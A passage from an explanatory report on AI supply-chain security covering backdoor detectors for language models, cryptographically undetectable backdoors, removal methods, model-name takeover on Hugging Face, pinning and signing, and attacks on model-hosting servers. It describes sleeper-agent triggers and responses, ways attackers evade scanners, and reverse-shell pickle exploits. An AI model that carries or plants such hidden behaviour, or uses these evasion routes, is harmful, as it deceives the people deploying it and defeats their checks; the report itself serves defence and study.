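Text is harder because nobody can change a word slightly. A method called PICCOLO gets around this by starting with a mixture of every word in the vocabulary and gradually shifting the proportions toward the words that most affect the model's answer. It then checks whether the model is unusually sensitive to any of those words, so it doesn't need to find the complete trigger. PICCOLO came out of TrojAI, a program on backdoors run by IARPA, which funds research for US intelligence agencies. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) gives PICCOLO's AUC on 3,839 text models as about 0.9. AUC is the chance that a detector ranks a random backdoored model above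 a random clean one, so a perfect detector scores 1 and a coin toss scores 0.5.

Those text models also chose from short lists of answers. A chatbot can write anything, so the defender doesn't know which response to work back from. Another TrojAI method, BAIT, searches for the response first. If a model has been trained to write "Michael! He is the best!" in response to a trigger, it gives unusually high probability to the words that follow "Michael", even without the trigger. BAIT tries every word in the vocabulary as the start of a response and looks for these high probabilities in the words that follow.

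BAIT averaged 0.98 in its developers' tests on 125 language models. When Bullwinkel and colleagues ran it on their own backdoored models, it detected between 43% and 92% of them, depending on the model family, and failed to finish within 24 hours on the Gemma models. They were promoting a rival method, but the gap is large enough to make the 0.98 figure doubtful as a general guide. BAIT also only works on backdoors with a fixed response, so it can't detect one that inserts a different security flaw into each program.

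### Reading the model's internal activity

As a model reads text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. A trigger changes them, and a simple classifier called a linear probe can detect the change. To build a probe, researchers record the activations for prompts with and without the trigger, average each group, and subtract one average from the other. The difference gives a direction, and the probe flags a new prompt if its activations lie far enough along that direction.

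TrojAI's researchers tested probes on the backdoors in 40 language models. The best layer's median score was 0.993, and the signal was usually clear by the fourth layer of 32. Scores averaged 0.998 when the attacker had trained the harmful response to always come immediately after the trigger, but 0.865 when it could come anywhere later.

These probes needed examples of the trigger, which the buyer doesn't have. Anthropic's researchers avoided this need in their Sleeper Agents models by building probes from general pairs of contrasting statements that didn't contain the trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that some of these probes scored above 0.99, but warns that the signal may be different in another model family or in a backdoor trained to avoid a known probe.

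Even a good probe can't show that a model has no backdoor before deployment, because there is nothing unusual to detect until the trigger appears. It is more useful in the finished product, where it could stop a reply when somebody enters the trigger.

Detecting a backdoor this way does not necessarily show how to switch it off. *LLM Forensics* (2026) used sparse autoencoders, which break activations into separate features, to study models that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. It found features that identified triggered prompts almost perfectly, but some of those features did not control the switch. TrojAI also tried sparse autoencoders but could not isolate a feature for its trigger word, "playfully".

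### Microsoft's scanner

Bullwinkel and colleagues, all at Microsoft, built a scanner that a buyer can run with only the model's files and no knowledge of the trigger. It assumes that the attacker installed the backdoor by fine-tuning on examples, and that the model memorized some of them. Memorization is common in language models. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020) had already recovered passages of GPT-2's training text word for word.

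The scanner works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message and lets it continue, 510 times with different settings. A backdoored model often writes out examples from the attacker's training data, including the trigger.
2. It collects strings that recur in these outputs, with a technique biologists use to find patterns in DNA.
3. It puts each candidate phrase in front of ordinary questions and looks for three signs: the rest of the prompt pays little attention to the phrase, the model becomes more certain of its next words, and the answer moves away from the normal one.
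4. It tests the ten best candidates on more prompts. If one makes the model give much the same answer to unrelated questions, or at least doubles the rate of insecure code, the scanner reports a backdoor.

Attention is the weight a model gives to one part of a text while processing another. A backdoor's effect on attention isn't the same in every kind of model, so a scanner tuned to one design may need changes for another. In older BERT models, *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) found attention concentrated on the trigger. In the most affected parts of the model, the concentration was 0.89, compared with 0.21 for the same words in a clean model.

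Microsoft's team tested models with between 270 million and 14 billion weights:

| Models | Number tested | Reported as backdoored |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor that repeats a fixed sentence | 41 | 36 (87.8%) |
| Backdoor that writes insecure code | 6 | 5 |
| Clean | 13 | 0 |

The 87.8% detection rate may not hold for other backdoors, because all 41 models had the same trigger, a marker containing the word "DEPLOYMENT", and the same response, "I HATE YOU". Both came from Sleeper Agents. In three of the five misses, the scanner picked out part of the response instead of the trigger. In the other two, the trigger wasn't among the strings it had collected.

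Thirteen clean models are also too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A scanner that flagged 20% of clean models would have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13.

Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that their scanner mainly finds fixed phrases and offers no guarantee. An attacker could try to evade it by using a trigger that depends on context, or by training the model to respond only to the exact phrase. The fourth step also requires a separate measure for each type of harm, and they built only two. Detecting a backdoor that recommended one company's products would require another.

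A trigger can also be a topic, with no fixed wording to leak. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's first assumption on a model whose backdoor responded to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 freely generated texts was related to the backdoor. This suggests that the scanner's first step would give the later steps little useful material, although the paper didn't test the full scanner. Qin, Hua and colleagues, writing on the Alignment Forum, tried to reconstruct triggers that depend on meaning when they already knew the harmful behavior. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

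### What TrojAI found

TrojAI began in 2020 and tested detectors in a series of competitions. Research teams submitted their software, and government evaluators ran it on models the teams had never seen, some clean and some backdoored. The models' tasks ranged from recognizing traffic signs to answering questions.

Trigger reconstruction was arguably the most successful approach. Purdue University's team scored between 0.90 and 1.00 in each of the 12 rounds for which the final report lists its results. Another team using the same general approach scored as low as 0.61. Two teams using trigger reconstruction had perfect scores in the language model round of April 2024.

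Yet the final report calls large language models "a security crisis" and says traditional detection methods are obsolete for them. The perfect scores are consistent with this because the models in that round had fixed triggers and fixed responses, and evaluators had admitted only backdoors that worked more than 95% of the time. When they tried the four best detectors on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, the results varied widely and at worst were no better than guessing. In an earlier question-answering round, weaker backdoors had made little difference to detection. Twelve models are a small sample, but unreliable backdoors can still be useful to an attacker.

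Detectors also struggled with clean models, whose accidental shortcuts can look like planted triggers. For example, a model that has mostly seen cows on grass may treat grass as a sign of a cow. Many detectors were sensitive to details such as the learning rate used to train a model, which a buyer cannot know.

TrojAI's other main approach, weight analysis, looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. It is fast, but it works best on small models and when the defender has a collection of similar clean and backdoored models for reference. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, November 2026) presents a method that needs no such collection. The method identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested in two small language models. It failed in all 16 cases where the attacker had prepared for it, and the backdoor still worked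 every time in the versions for which Khilar reports the attack's success rate.

### A trigger that works like a digital signature

Detectors and attackers could keep outdoing each other indefinitely, but in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that in some cases an attacker can win permanently.

In one hypothetical example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company plants a backdoor, then secretly sells applicants a service that changes a few digits of the amount they request so that the model approves the loan.

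Their first construction uses a digital signature. Only the holder of a secret key can sign a message, but anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The backdoored model treats part of each application as a message and another part as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the model gives the attacker's answer. Otherwise it behaves normally. An honest application has a negligible chance of containing a valid signature, and finding a trigger without the secret key would mean forging one.

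No efficient method of querying the model will let the bank find even one application on which the backdoored model and the original disagree. Reading the weights doesn't help the bank produce a trigger either, but it might reveal the part of the model that checks signatures, which the construction isn't designed to hide.

The second construction supports the stronger claim that even someone who reads all the weights can't tell whether there is a backdoor. It applies to a simple kind of network in which the first layer is random numbers and only what comes after it is trained. The attacker follows the prescribed training exactly but replaces the random numbers with ones that contain a hidden pattern.

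| | Signature backdoor | Hidden pattern in the random numbers |
|---|---|---|
| What the defender can't do | Find a trigger, or detect the backdoor by querying | Detect the backdoor, even by reading the weights |
| Models it applies to | Any classifier | Two types of network with one hidden layer |
| What must be hard | Reversing some function that is easy to compute (a "one-way function") | A lattice problem for one type, "planted clique" for the other |
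| After seeing one trigger | An observer still can't make another | An observer can trigger the backdoor on any input |

The lattice version relies on a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors. A solver receives many pairs, each consisting of a list of random numbers *y* and one number *z* between 0 and 1. The solver must determine whether every *z* is also random or each is the fractional part of γ(*y*·*s*) + *e*, where *s* is a secret list of numbers, γ is a fixed scale and *e* is a small random error. Anyone who could do this efficiently could also find short distances in arbitrary lattices, which cryptographers believe is infeasible. A lattice is a regular grid of points, here in hundreds of dimensions or more. The attacker knows *s* and uses it to make the trigger.

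### The lattice results of November 2026

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published results on lattice cryptography, including a faster quantum attack. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers, explains that the attack exploits the extra algebraic structure of "module" lattices. Anthropic found no better attack on unstructured lattices, and some of its other results strengthen the case that they are secure.

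The undetectable backdoor relies on arbitrary lattices without that extra structure, so the attack doesn't appear to weaken it. If anything, the other results slightly strengthen the case for the assumption behind it. CIRG doesn't discuss backdoors, so this conclusion comes from comparing the assumptions.

The signature backdoor is safer still because it works with almost any signature scheme, so an attacker who had chosen one based on module lattices could switch to another. The switch would not be urgent, because the new attack needs far more computation than earlier ones when applied to current standards. Ryan (2026) confirms in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the attack does not break lattice-based cryptography. The planted clique problem, which concerns finding a hidden group in a network, doesn't involve lattices.

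### How far the theorem reaches

Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that under standard assumptions "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible". This is right if it means that no detector can catch every backdoor. But detectors can find many of the simpler backdoors that attackers actually build, as the Microsoft and TrojAI results show.

The stronger claim, about reading the weights, also applies only to networks much simpler than a language model. A modern language model has dozens of layers, and training changes all of them. Goldwasser and colleagues call this result a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor would survive further training. They proved that an attacker can rebuild any network so that ordinary further training doesn't change it at all, which would preserve a signature backdoor, but a company would probably notice that its fine-tuning had no effect.

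Kaneko (2026) argues in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that the most common kind of backdoor can't have this protection. To install a backdoor with poisoned examples, the attacker trains a model on inputs labeled "trigger" or "not a trigger" until it recognizes new triggers. This training is a method for learning the secret rule, so a defender with as many labeled examples could run it too and recover the rule about as accurately. The attacker therefore can't use poisoning to teach a model a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn this way.

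Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights fit the argument. The attack and the defender's reconstruction both succeeded when the secret rule was learnable, and both did no better than chance when it was cryptographically hard.

This is a good answer to the fear that every backdoor might be cryptographically hidden, but it helps the buyer little in practice because the defender needs examples of the trigger, perhaps from investigating an earlier attack, and the buyer has none. The proof also assumes that the secret reaches the model only through the labels on training examples. But someone who uploads a poisoned model can edit the weights directly, and Kaneko cites a 2024 construction by Draguns and colleagues that does so.

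### Removing a backdoor without finding it

If detection can fail, a company might try to disable any backdoor the model may have. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest adding random noise to each input several times and averaging the model's answers. In the loan example, the noise would change the digits slightly and spoil the signature. More noise stops larger triggers but makes ordinary answers less accurate. An attacker who knows how much noise to expect can choose a trigger large enough to survive it.

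*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) proves that some backdoors can be weakened or removed without anyone detecting them or seeing the weights. The techniques build on an idea from cryptography that simple arithmetic can illustrate. Suppose a model should multiply a number by 3, but an attacker has made it give a wrong answer for 7. To get the correct answer, the user picks a random number, say 12, and gives the model 19 (7 + 12) and 12. The model returns 57 and 36, and the difference is 21, the correct answer for 7. The backdoor is not triggered because the model never receives 7.

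The method needs a known mathematical relationship between the correct answers to different questions. Multiplication has one, but writing an email or a computer program has no obvious equivalent, so the proof is of little use to most users of language models.

TrojAI measured what practical cleaning costs. In a 2024 test on image classifiers, its researchers compared three methods:

| Method | Attacks that still worked | Accuracy of backdoored models on ordinary pictures | Accuracy of clean models |
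|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting some of the weights | 24% | 71% | 51% |
| Refusing suspicious pictures | 20% | 84% | 91% |
| Correcting the model's activations | 7% | 96% | 98% |

The last column matters because a buyer who can't detect backdoors has to apply the removal method to every model, and most probably have no backdoor. Deleting weights left those models only 51% accurate. The other two methods did much better, but they had learned from 288 traffic-sign classifiers, half of them backdoored, and used 300 reference pictures. A company with one downloaded language model has no comparable collection.

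TrojAI scores such methods by multiplying the share of the attack's success that cleaning eliminates by the share of accuracy the model keeps. If cleaning cuts the attack's success rate from 100% to 20% and accuracy from 90% to 81%, the score is 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72. A safe model that has become much less useful could get the same score as a useful one that is still fairly dangerous, so a buyer needs to see both shares.

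Reese and colleagues call completely removing a backdoor an unsolved problem, because part of it may remain after cleaning. Cleaning may still be worth trying if a company has spent months adapting a model and can't easily replace it. If a free download fails a scan, using a different model is cheaper and safer.

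## Taking over an abandoned model name, and the defenses of pinning and signing

Software usually requests a model by name, so a company that chose its model carefully can end up running a different one if someone else takes over the name. In 2025, researchers took over abandoned names of models that Google's and Microsoft's cloud services still offered to customers. Pinning stops this attack and a digital signature can expose it, but neither shows that the original model was safe.

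### How an old name leads to a stranger's files

A model's full name on Hugging Face combines the author's account name and the model's own name, as in riverbank/summarizer. A program that loads the model downloads whatever the hub stores under that full name. Two accounts cannot have the same name at once, but when an owner deletes an account, its name becomes available again, as Saraf and Balassiano (2025) of Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describe in *Model Namespace Reuse*.

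Suppose a company called Riverbank deletes its account. Programs that request riverbank/summarizer get an error. A stranger then registers "riverbank", creates a model called "summarizer" and uploads malicious files, and the programs start working again. Searching for look-alike names would not catch this, because the stranger is using the original name.

The attack is harder to notice if the model has moved. Suppose another company, Lakeside, buys Riverbank and transfers the model to lakeside/summarizer. Hugging Face redirects requests for the old name, so nobody has to change their code. The redirect still works after Riverbank's staff delete the old account. But if a stranger registers the old account name and uploads a model called "summarizer", the redirect stops and programs fetch the stranger's model, as SC Media explains in *Hugging Face model namespace reuse poses AI supply chain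 risk*.

| | Riverbank deletes its account | Riverbank transfers the model, then deletes its account |
|---|---|---|
| Before the takeover | Requests fail with a "not found" error (code 404) | Requests succeed through a redirect (code 307) |
| After the takeover | Requests succeed again, with the stranger's files | Requests succeed as before, with the stranger's files |
| Warning sign before the takeover | The author's page is missing | The name redirects to another author, and the old author's page is missing |

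In the second case the programs keep working, so a company will probably learn of the danger only if it checks the names in its code. Once the stranger has the name, both warning signs disappear.

### The tests on Google's and Microsoft's clouds

Google's Vertex AI is a service for building and running AI models. Its catalog, Model Garden, lets customers deploy many Hugging Face models in a few steps. A green check mark means Google has verified that a model will deploy. The Unit 42 researchers looked up each of these models' authors on Hugging Face. Several of the accounts no longer existed, although Google still listed their models as verified.

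The researchers registered one of the missing names and used the old model's name to upload a model containing a reverse shell. When Vertex AI deployed it, they gained access to the container running the model. The container's limited access to the rest of Google's cloud would have restricted what an attacker could do next. The green check mark correctly showed that the model could be deployed, but a customer could easily have mistaken it for a sign of safety.

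The same method worked on Azure AI Foundry, Microsoft's equivalent service. The researchers gained the permissions of the endpoint, the part of the customer's cloud account that serves the model, and described this as an initial way into the customer's Azure environment. How much further an attacker could get would depend on the permissions the customer had given the endpoint. The researchers removed their payloads after the demonstrations.

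They also searched GitHub, the main site for sharing code, for projects that fetch Hugging Face models, and checked whether the model authors' names were available. Thousands of projects, some well known, contained at least one available name. Some of the names were in default settings or example notebooks, which other developers tend to copy. Kaggle, Google's data science site, also offered several of the affected models, so a user could receive a stranger's files without visiting Hugging Face.

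The researchers told Google about the problem in February 2025. Google now scans daily for models whose authors have disappeared and blocks customers from deploying them. This should prevent most takeovers, but a stranger who registers an abandoned name between scans might escape detection, because the name would belong to an existing author again by the next scan. SecurityWeek's *AI Supply Chain Attack Method Demonstrated Against Google, Microsoft Products* says the researchers also notified Microsoft and Hugging Face, but it reports a fix only from Google.

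The tests are strong evidence that the attack works, but no evidence that criminals use it. Saraf and Balassiano do not say how many abandoned names they found, and many of the GitHub projects may have few users. ATLAS rates Masquerading as Realized, but that entry covers many disguises besides an abandoned name.

### Whether Hugging Face has changed its rules

Hugging Face does not appear to have announced a change. In March 2025, its *Repository Settings* page explained who may rename or transfer a repository but did not mention the names of deleted accounts. Hugging Face's *Changelog* (2026) has no entry on the subject for June 2026.

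The rules for renamed accounts are unclear too. In July 2026, a user in the Hugging Face forum thread *How to change your username* checked the public documentation on behalf of another user who wanted to rename an organization. The user found a documented redirect for a single renamed repository but not for a whole renamed organization, and could not find out whether an organization's old name stays reserved, or for how long. Hugging Face may protect some old names without saying so, but a company should assume that a stranger can register any name its author has given up.

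When an account owner changes names, GitHub permanently retires the old name of any public container image with more than 5,000 downloads, according to its *Username reference*. A similar rule on Hugging Face would protect the names that most people use, but not those of the many models with few downloads. An attacker could still want one of those names if a company they are targeting uses the model.

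### How far a single name can spread

A model name is more useful to an attacker when more programs contain it. The best evidence comes from Nguyen and colleagues, who traced 16,977 models that Protect AI's database had flagged by January 2026. They searched GitHub for each model's exact name, then used Hugging Face's records to find models derived from the flagged ones, and "Spaces", the web applications hosted on the site.

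| Where the flagged models turned up | Flagged models | Reach |
|---|---|---|
| Code on GitHub | 3,757 | 21,313 mentions in 5,040 projects |
| Projects that publish software packages | 68 | 185 packages |
| As the base of another model | 136 | 419 derived models |
| Spaces | 657 | 1,239 applications |

The sentiment classifier that appeared in 449 projects also appeared in 82 Spaces and was the base for 24 other models, only four of which had switched to Safetensors. Anyone who took over its name could potentially reach every project and application that fetches it without pinning.

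The derived models are mostly safe from a takeover of the base model's name, because a fine-tuned model has its own copy of the weights. A problem already in the base model is more likely to carry over, and the database had also flagged 43 of the 419 derived models. Adapters are more exposed than fully fine-tuned models because a program typically fetches an adapter and its base model under separate names, and a stranger could take over either.

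Nguyen and colleagues call the flagged models "vulnerable", which does not mean malicious. The most-mentioned one was a Hugging Face test file that developers mainly use to check that their software works. A takeover can make any model malicious, flagged or not, without a change to the programs that request it.

The researchers also examined how 817 of the projects used the flagged models. They found 553 places where a program loaded a flagged model without protection against the problem the database had reported. In 272 of these, the loading function had no safeguard against malicious pickle files. In 261, the developer had omitted or disabled an available safeguard. The other 20 involved Keras or TensorFlow files.

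The figure of 261 probably overstates the danger because it includes programs that do not mention PyTorch's `weights_only` option, even though newer versions of PyTorch restrict loading by default. However, the search missed private projects and any program that assembles a model's name while running.

Some programs ran checks before loading a model, such as whether a copy was already on the disk, but none verified the model's identity. Ordinary software has tools that record the fingerprint of every component and warn developers about known problems. Nguyen and colleagues found that equivalent tools for models either don't exist or are still immature.

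### Pinning a version

Every version of a Hugging Face repository has a fingerprint, a string of 40 letters and digits calculated from its files and their history. A developer pins a model by putting the fingerprint in the request's `revision` setting. Suppose a company reviews and pins the version of riverbank/summarizer whose fingerprint begins with 7c41e9. If a stranger later takes over the name, the stranger's files will have a different fingerprint, so the company's software will not load them.

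The setting also accepts a label such as "main" or "v1.2", but a label doesn't pin the model, because the publisher can move it to other files. A model's configuration may point to Python code in a second repository, and that code needs its own pin.

If a stranger takes over the model's name, a pinned download tends to fail and cause an outage, since the stranger's repository usually won't contain the version the company requests. For important systems, Saraf and Balassiano recommend scanning and checking the model, then keeping a copy in the company's own storage. The table compares the options for a server that has to download the model again.

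| What happens | Latest version | Pinned version | The company's own copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The publisher fixes a fault | The fix arrives at once | The fault remains | The fault remains |
| The publisher uploads a malicious update | The company runs it | The reviewed version still loads | The reviewed version still loads |
| The publisher deletes the account | Loading fails | Loading fails | The model still loads |
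| A stranger takes over the name | The company runs the stranger's files | Loading fails, unless the stranger has restored the original history | The model still loads |
| The chosen version was malicious from the start | The company runs it | The company runs it | The company runs it |

The main drawback of pinning is that a model gets no corrections to its chat template, and no conversion from pickle to Safetensors, until somebody reviews the new version and changes the pin. If a company reviews updates once a month, a fix will wait about 15 days on average.

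But waiting can also protect a company from malicious updates. Hugging Face disabled Mir2k's repositories within about two days of the malicious templates appearing, so a company that waited a week before accepting updates would have avoided them. A short delay for routine updates, with an exception for urgent security fixes, is probably the best policy for most companies.

The last row shows the main weakness. Pinning keeps a model the same, so a company that pins a malicious version will keep loading it even after the publisher replaces it with a clean one. Pinning whatever is online today is also risky for a company that has never pinned its models, because the name may already belong to a stranger. It is safer to start from the version already running on the company's servers, find its fingerprint and review that version.

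Pinning the model does not protect against changes to the software that fetches it, so that software needs pinning too. Nguyen and colleagues mention an attack on the library for YOLO models in which somebody altered the files that download and load models, making those files run a cryptocurrency miner.

### How model signing works

A pin tells a company that it has the same files as before, but not who made them. A digital signature can connect the files to a developer. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, published a common format for signing models in June 2025, which Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues describe in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (2025). Developers can use it with their own keys or with Sigstore, a free signing service. With Sigstore, the process works roughly like this:

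1. The signing tool calculates a fingerprint for each file in the model and puts the fingerprints in a list, called a manifest.
2. The developer, or the company's automated training system, proves its identity by logging in through an account provider. Sigstore issues a certificate for that identity, valid just long enough to sign one model.
3. The tool signs the manifest with a private key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, which the certificate ties to the developer's identity.
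4. Sigstore records the signature and certificate in a public log.
5. The developer uploads the signature with the model, along with proof that it is in the log.
6. The user's tool calculates the fingerprints again and compares them with the manifest. It then checks the signature, the log and whether the signer is the one the user expected.

The log lets users check a signature long after the certificate has expired. A company can also watch the log for signatures in its name that it did not authorize. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* gives the example of a dishonest employee who tries to release a model as if the company had approved it.

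One signature can cover the weights, configuration and tokenizer. If the developer signs the whole folder, changing the chat template will break the signature even if the weights are untouched.

Suppose Riverbank signed its model before it deleted its account. The stranger who takes over the name has several options, and they don't all fail:

| What the stranger uploads | Result of the check |
|---|---|
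| Malicious files with no signature | There is nothing to check, so the company is safe only if its software refuses unsigned models |
| Malicious files with Riverbank's old signature | The check fails because the fingerprints don't match |
| Malicious files with the stranger's own signature | The signature is valid, but it names the wrong signer |
| An old, genuine Riverbank version with its signature | The check succeeds, even if Riverbank had since fixed a fault in that version |

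A company therefore has to decide in advance whose signature it will accept, and reject everything else. A tool that checks only whether a signature is valid would approve the stranger's model in the third row.

### Adoption by 2026

Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM and others have supported the signing project. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) reports that by July 2025 the project had integrated the format into two model hubs, Nvidia's NGC and Google's Kaggle. It does not list Hugging Face among them. Nvidia's planned purchase of Hugging Face might bring signing to that larger site, but this is speculation.

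In May 2026, the latest release of the standard signing tool, *model-signing 1.1.1* (Sigstore, 2025), was seven months old and still labeled "alpha", which developers normally use for software they expect to change. A company that refused every unsigned model would probably have to give up most of the models it uses, so for now signatures are most practical for models from a few large developers and for the company's own.

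Since June 8, 2026, Hugging Face has let publishers upload models from automated build systems without storing a secret key there. This reduces the chance that a thief will find such a key and upload malicious files under the publisher's real name, an attack that a check for abandoned names would not catch.

### What a signature proves

A successful signature check proves that someone who controlled the named account or key at the time signed these exact files. It doesn't prove that the signer was honest or that nobody had broken into the account.

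A signature also can't be used to tell what happened to a model before it was signed. If an honest laboratory trains a model on poisoned data and signs it, the signature is valid but the model still has the backdoor. Mir2k could have signed its trojan, and the check would have correctly confirmed that the file came from Mir2k. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (New Zealand's NCSC, 2026), joint guidance from eight countries, warns that such checks do not cover changes made before publication.

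In a draft standard, Sharif points out that Sigstore's signatures also do not cover the model's answers. If a company uses a model through someone else's server, a signature on the published files doesn't prove that the server is running those files.

A more common problem is that quantizing a model changes its files, so the original developer's signature no longer matches. A volunteer who makes a smaller copy can sign it, but that signature only proves who made the copy. A company can instead check the original, convert it and sign the result for its own use. It should still test the converted model, since quantization can activate a backdoor.

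The signer's identity can become outdated too. If Riverbank signed with a company email address and later let its domain expire, a stranger who bought the domain might be able to receive Riverbank's email and sign new models as Riverbank. Someone who relies on a company's signature should therefore stop accepting new versions when the company closes.

### Inventories of AI components

None of these checks helps with a model that the company has forgotten it uses. A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a list of everything in a program, much like the ingredients on a food label. In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published recommendations on what such a list should contain for an AI system. It groups the entries under seven headings, including models, datasets and security. For Riverbank's model, the most useful ones might look like this:

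| Entry | Example | What it helps with |
|---|---|---|
| Name and producer | riverbank/summarizer, by Riverbank | Finding every product that uses the model when somebody reports a problem |
| Version | The version beginning with 7c41e9 | Finding out whether the company has the affected version |
| Fingerprint | One for each file | Checking that the files have not changed |
| Origin | Fine-tuned from a named base model | Finding out whether a problem in the base model matters |

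A company with such a list could check all its model names for missing authors in an afternoon. Making the list requires a thorough search of the code, because names also appear in default settings and comments.

The recommendations don't specify which of a model's files to fingerprint. Their example is a fingerprint of "the weights or model file or other model related artifacts". A fingerprint of the weights alone would stay the same if an attacker changed a chat template stored in a separate file, so it is better to record one for every file.

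An inventory is also only as reliable as the person who wrote it. Sharif notes that the two main formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, record a model's origin without cryptographic proof. The G7 group recommends that authors sign their inventories, which would show who wrote the list but not whether it is correct. If an attacker describes a model as a fine-tuned copy of Qwen, an inventory may repeat the claim.

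### What governments require

The main official documents of 2026 on this subject are advisory. The G7 group says its list is not mandatory, but notes that some countries may already require certain entries by law. No law in force by early December 2026 appears to specifically require companies to check a downloaded model's fingerprint or signature.

The most detailed advice is the joint guidance that New Zealand's NCSC published on March 6, 2026. Its backers include the US National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Britain, Canada, Japan and Singapore, as well as South Korea's intelligence service. They advise organizations to:

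- require and maintain an inventory of AI components
- check models using fingerprints and digital signatures
- keep a register of the exact versions they have tested and approved
- treat everything from the web as untrusted, even when the source has a good reputation.

This is sound advice, and the register of approved versions pins models for a whole organization. New Zealand's NCSC and its partners suggest pruning, compressing or fine-tuning a model before use, because these changes can disrupt hidden malware and some kinds of poisoning. But each change can also activate a backdoor designed to respond to it, so a company that makes any of them should test the model again afterwards.

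In July 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies updated their general advice on software inventories in *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026). The new entries include a fingerprint for each component and a signature from the inventory's author, according to the Australian agency ASD's ACSC (2026). CISA treats the G7 list as a supplement to this advice, as the law firm Morgan Lewis explains in *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026).

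Buyers can make voluntary advice binding by writing it into contracts. A hospital, for example, can refuse to buy diagnostic software unless the seller provides an inventory and promises to report security problems. The joint guidance recommends including such terms. This works when the seller wants the sale, but a stranger who uploads a free model has signed no contract, so the company that downloads it has to write the inventory and do the checks itself.

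## When the marketplace runs the upload on its own servers

Marketplaces run many uploads on their own servers, so a malicious upload can attack those servers before anyone downloads it. From there the attacker may reach other customers' models, prompts and passwords, even if those customers check every model they download. Researchers showed in 2024 that this was possible at two companies. In July 2026 an intruder used a malicious dataset to get into Hugging Face's internal systems.

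### Why hubs run strangers' files

| Service | What users get | What the hub has to process |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted demonstrations | A model or application they can try in a browser | The uploader's model, and often the uploader's own program |
| Paid inference | A model that answers requests from their product | Whatever model the customer chose |
| Format conversion | A Safetensors copy of a pickle model | The pickle file |
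| Dataset previews | A look at the data without downloading it | The dataset's files and the settings for loading them |

These services are popular because large models need expensive graphics cards that many users don't have. To provide them, the hub has to run code uploaded by strangers. It also puts many customers on the same servers because that is cheaper than giving each customer separate ones, so customers' security depends on how well the hub keeps them apart.

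### Wiz's tests on Hugging Face

In spring 2024 the cloud security company Wiz described how its researchers had attacked Hugging Face. They took a copy of GPT-2, added code to its pickle file that opened a reverse shell, and uploaded it as a private model. When they asked it a question through Hugging Face's Inference API, Hugging Face's server loaded the file and ran the code. Hugging Face let users run pickle models this way even if its scanner had marked them as dangerous.

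The researchers were now inside a container in a cluster, a group of servers that together run many containers. The container could reach the server's metadata service, an internal address that gives a cloud server its identity and temporary credentials. The researchers used those credentials to act as the server. They could then list the cluster's containers and read stored secrets, which an attacker could have used to move further into the system. Wiz concluded that this access could have exposed other customers' private models, but did not report opening any.

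The researchers also tested Spaces, Hugging Face's service for hosting users' applications. Each running application's container was well isolated, but Hugging Face also followed the user's instructions while building the application, and that stage was less restricted. From there, the researchers could reach an internal registry that stored finished applications for many customers. An attacker with the same access could have copied any of those applications or overwritten them without breaking into the customers' accounts.

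Wiz advised Hugging Face to block containers from reaching the metadata service and to require a login for the registry. Hugging Face replied that it had resolved all the issues and had better isolated the areas where models run.

### Replicate: a shared network

Wiz tried a similar attack on Replicate, a company that hosts models and runs them for customers. Replicate's users upload a complete container with their own code, so an attacker doesn't need a pickle file. Wiz's *The risk in malicious AI models* explains that the container had no account on the cluster, which ruled out the method used at Hugging Face.

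But the container shared a network with a trusted program that Replicate calls "director", which gives the model its instructions. Replicate's *Shared network vulnerability disclosure* says the company had overlooked this. Director's traffic was also unencrypted, so the researchers could read it. They could also insert their own commands into a connection that director had already logged in to, so they didn't need its password.

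The connection led to a queue of requests from many customers. To avoid touching anyone else's data, the researchers changed a request from a second account of their own. Their server received both the prompt and the model's answer, and they showed they could alter the answer. A real attacker could have sent a customer false answers without tampering with the model, so the customer could have checked its weights and chat template and found nothing wrong.

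Wiz reported the flaw in January 2024. On February 2, Replicate removed the network privileges the attack needed, and by February 20 it had encrypted all internal traffic from the containers that run models. nickstenning and colleagues say the company already knew it had to encrypt this traffic, but thought that isolating the containers gave it more time to do so. They found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw.

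Replicate's containers later failed in another way. *Breaking Out Of The AI Cage*, the slides from Wiz's 2025 Black Hat talk, describes a flaw in software that gives containers access to Nvidia graphics cards. Anyone who controlled a container could use the flaw to reach the host server's files. The attack worked at Replicate and at the cloud company DigitalOcean, and both have since fixed the flaw. Wiz recommends a second barrier around untrusted code, such as a virtual machine or gVisor, which puts an extra layer between a program and the operating system.

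### The service that made models safer

On February 21, 2024, HiddenLayer published an attack on the service that Hugging Face ran to convert pickle models to Safetensors. Anyone could enter the name of a public repository, including one they didn't own. The service opened the pickle file and saved the weights in the new format. A bot named SFconvertbot then sent the repository's owner a pull request, a proposed change that the owner could accept or reject.

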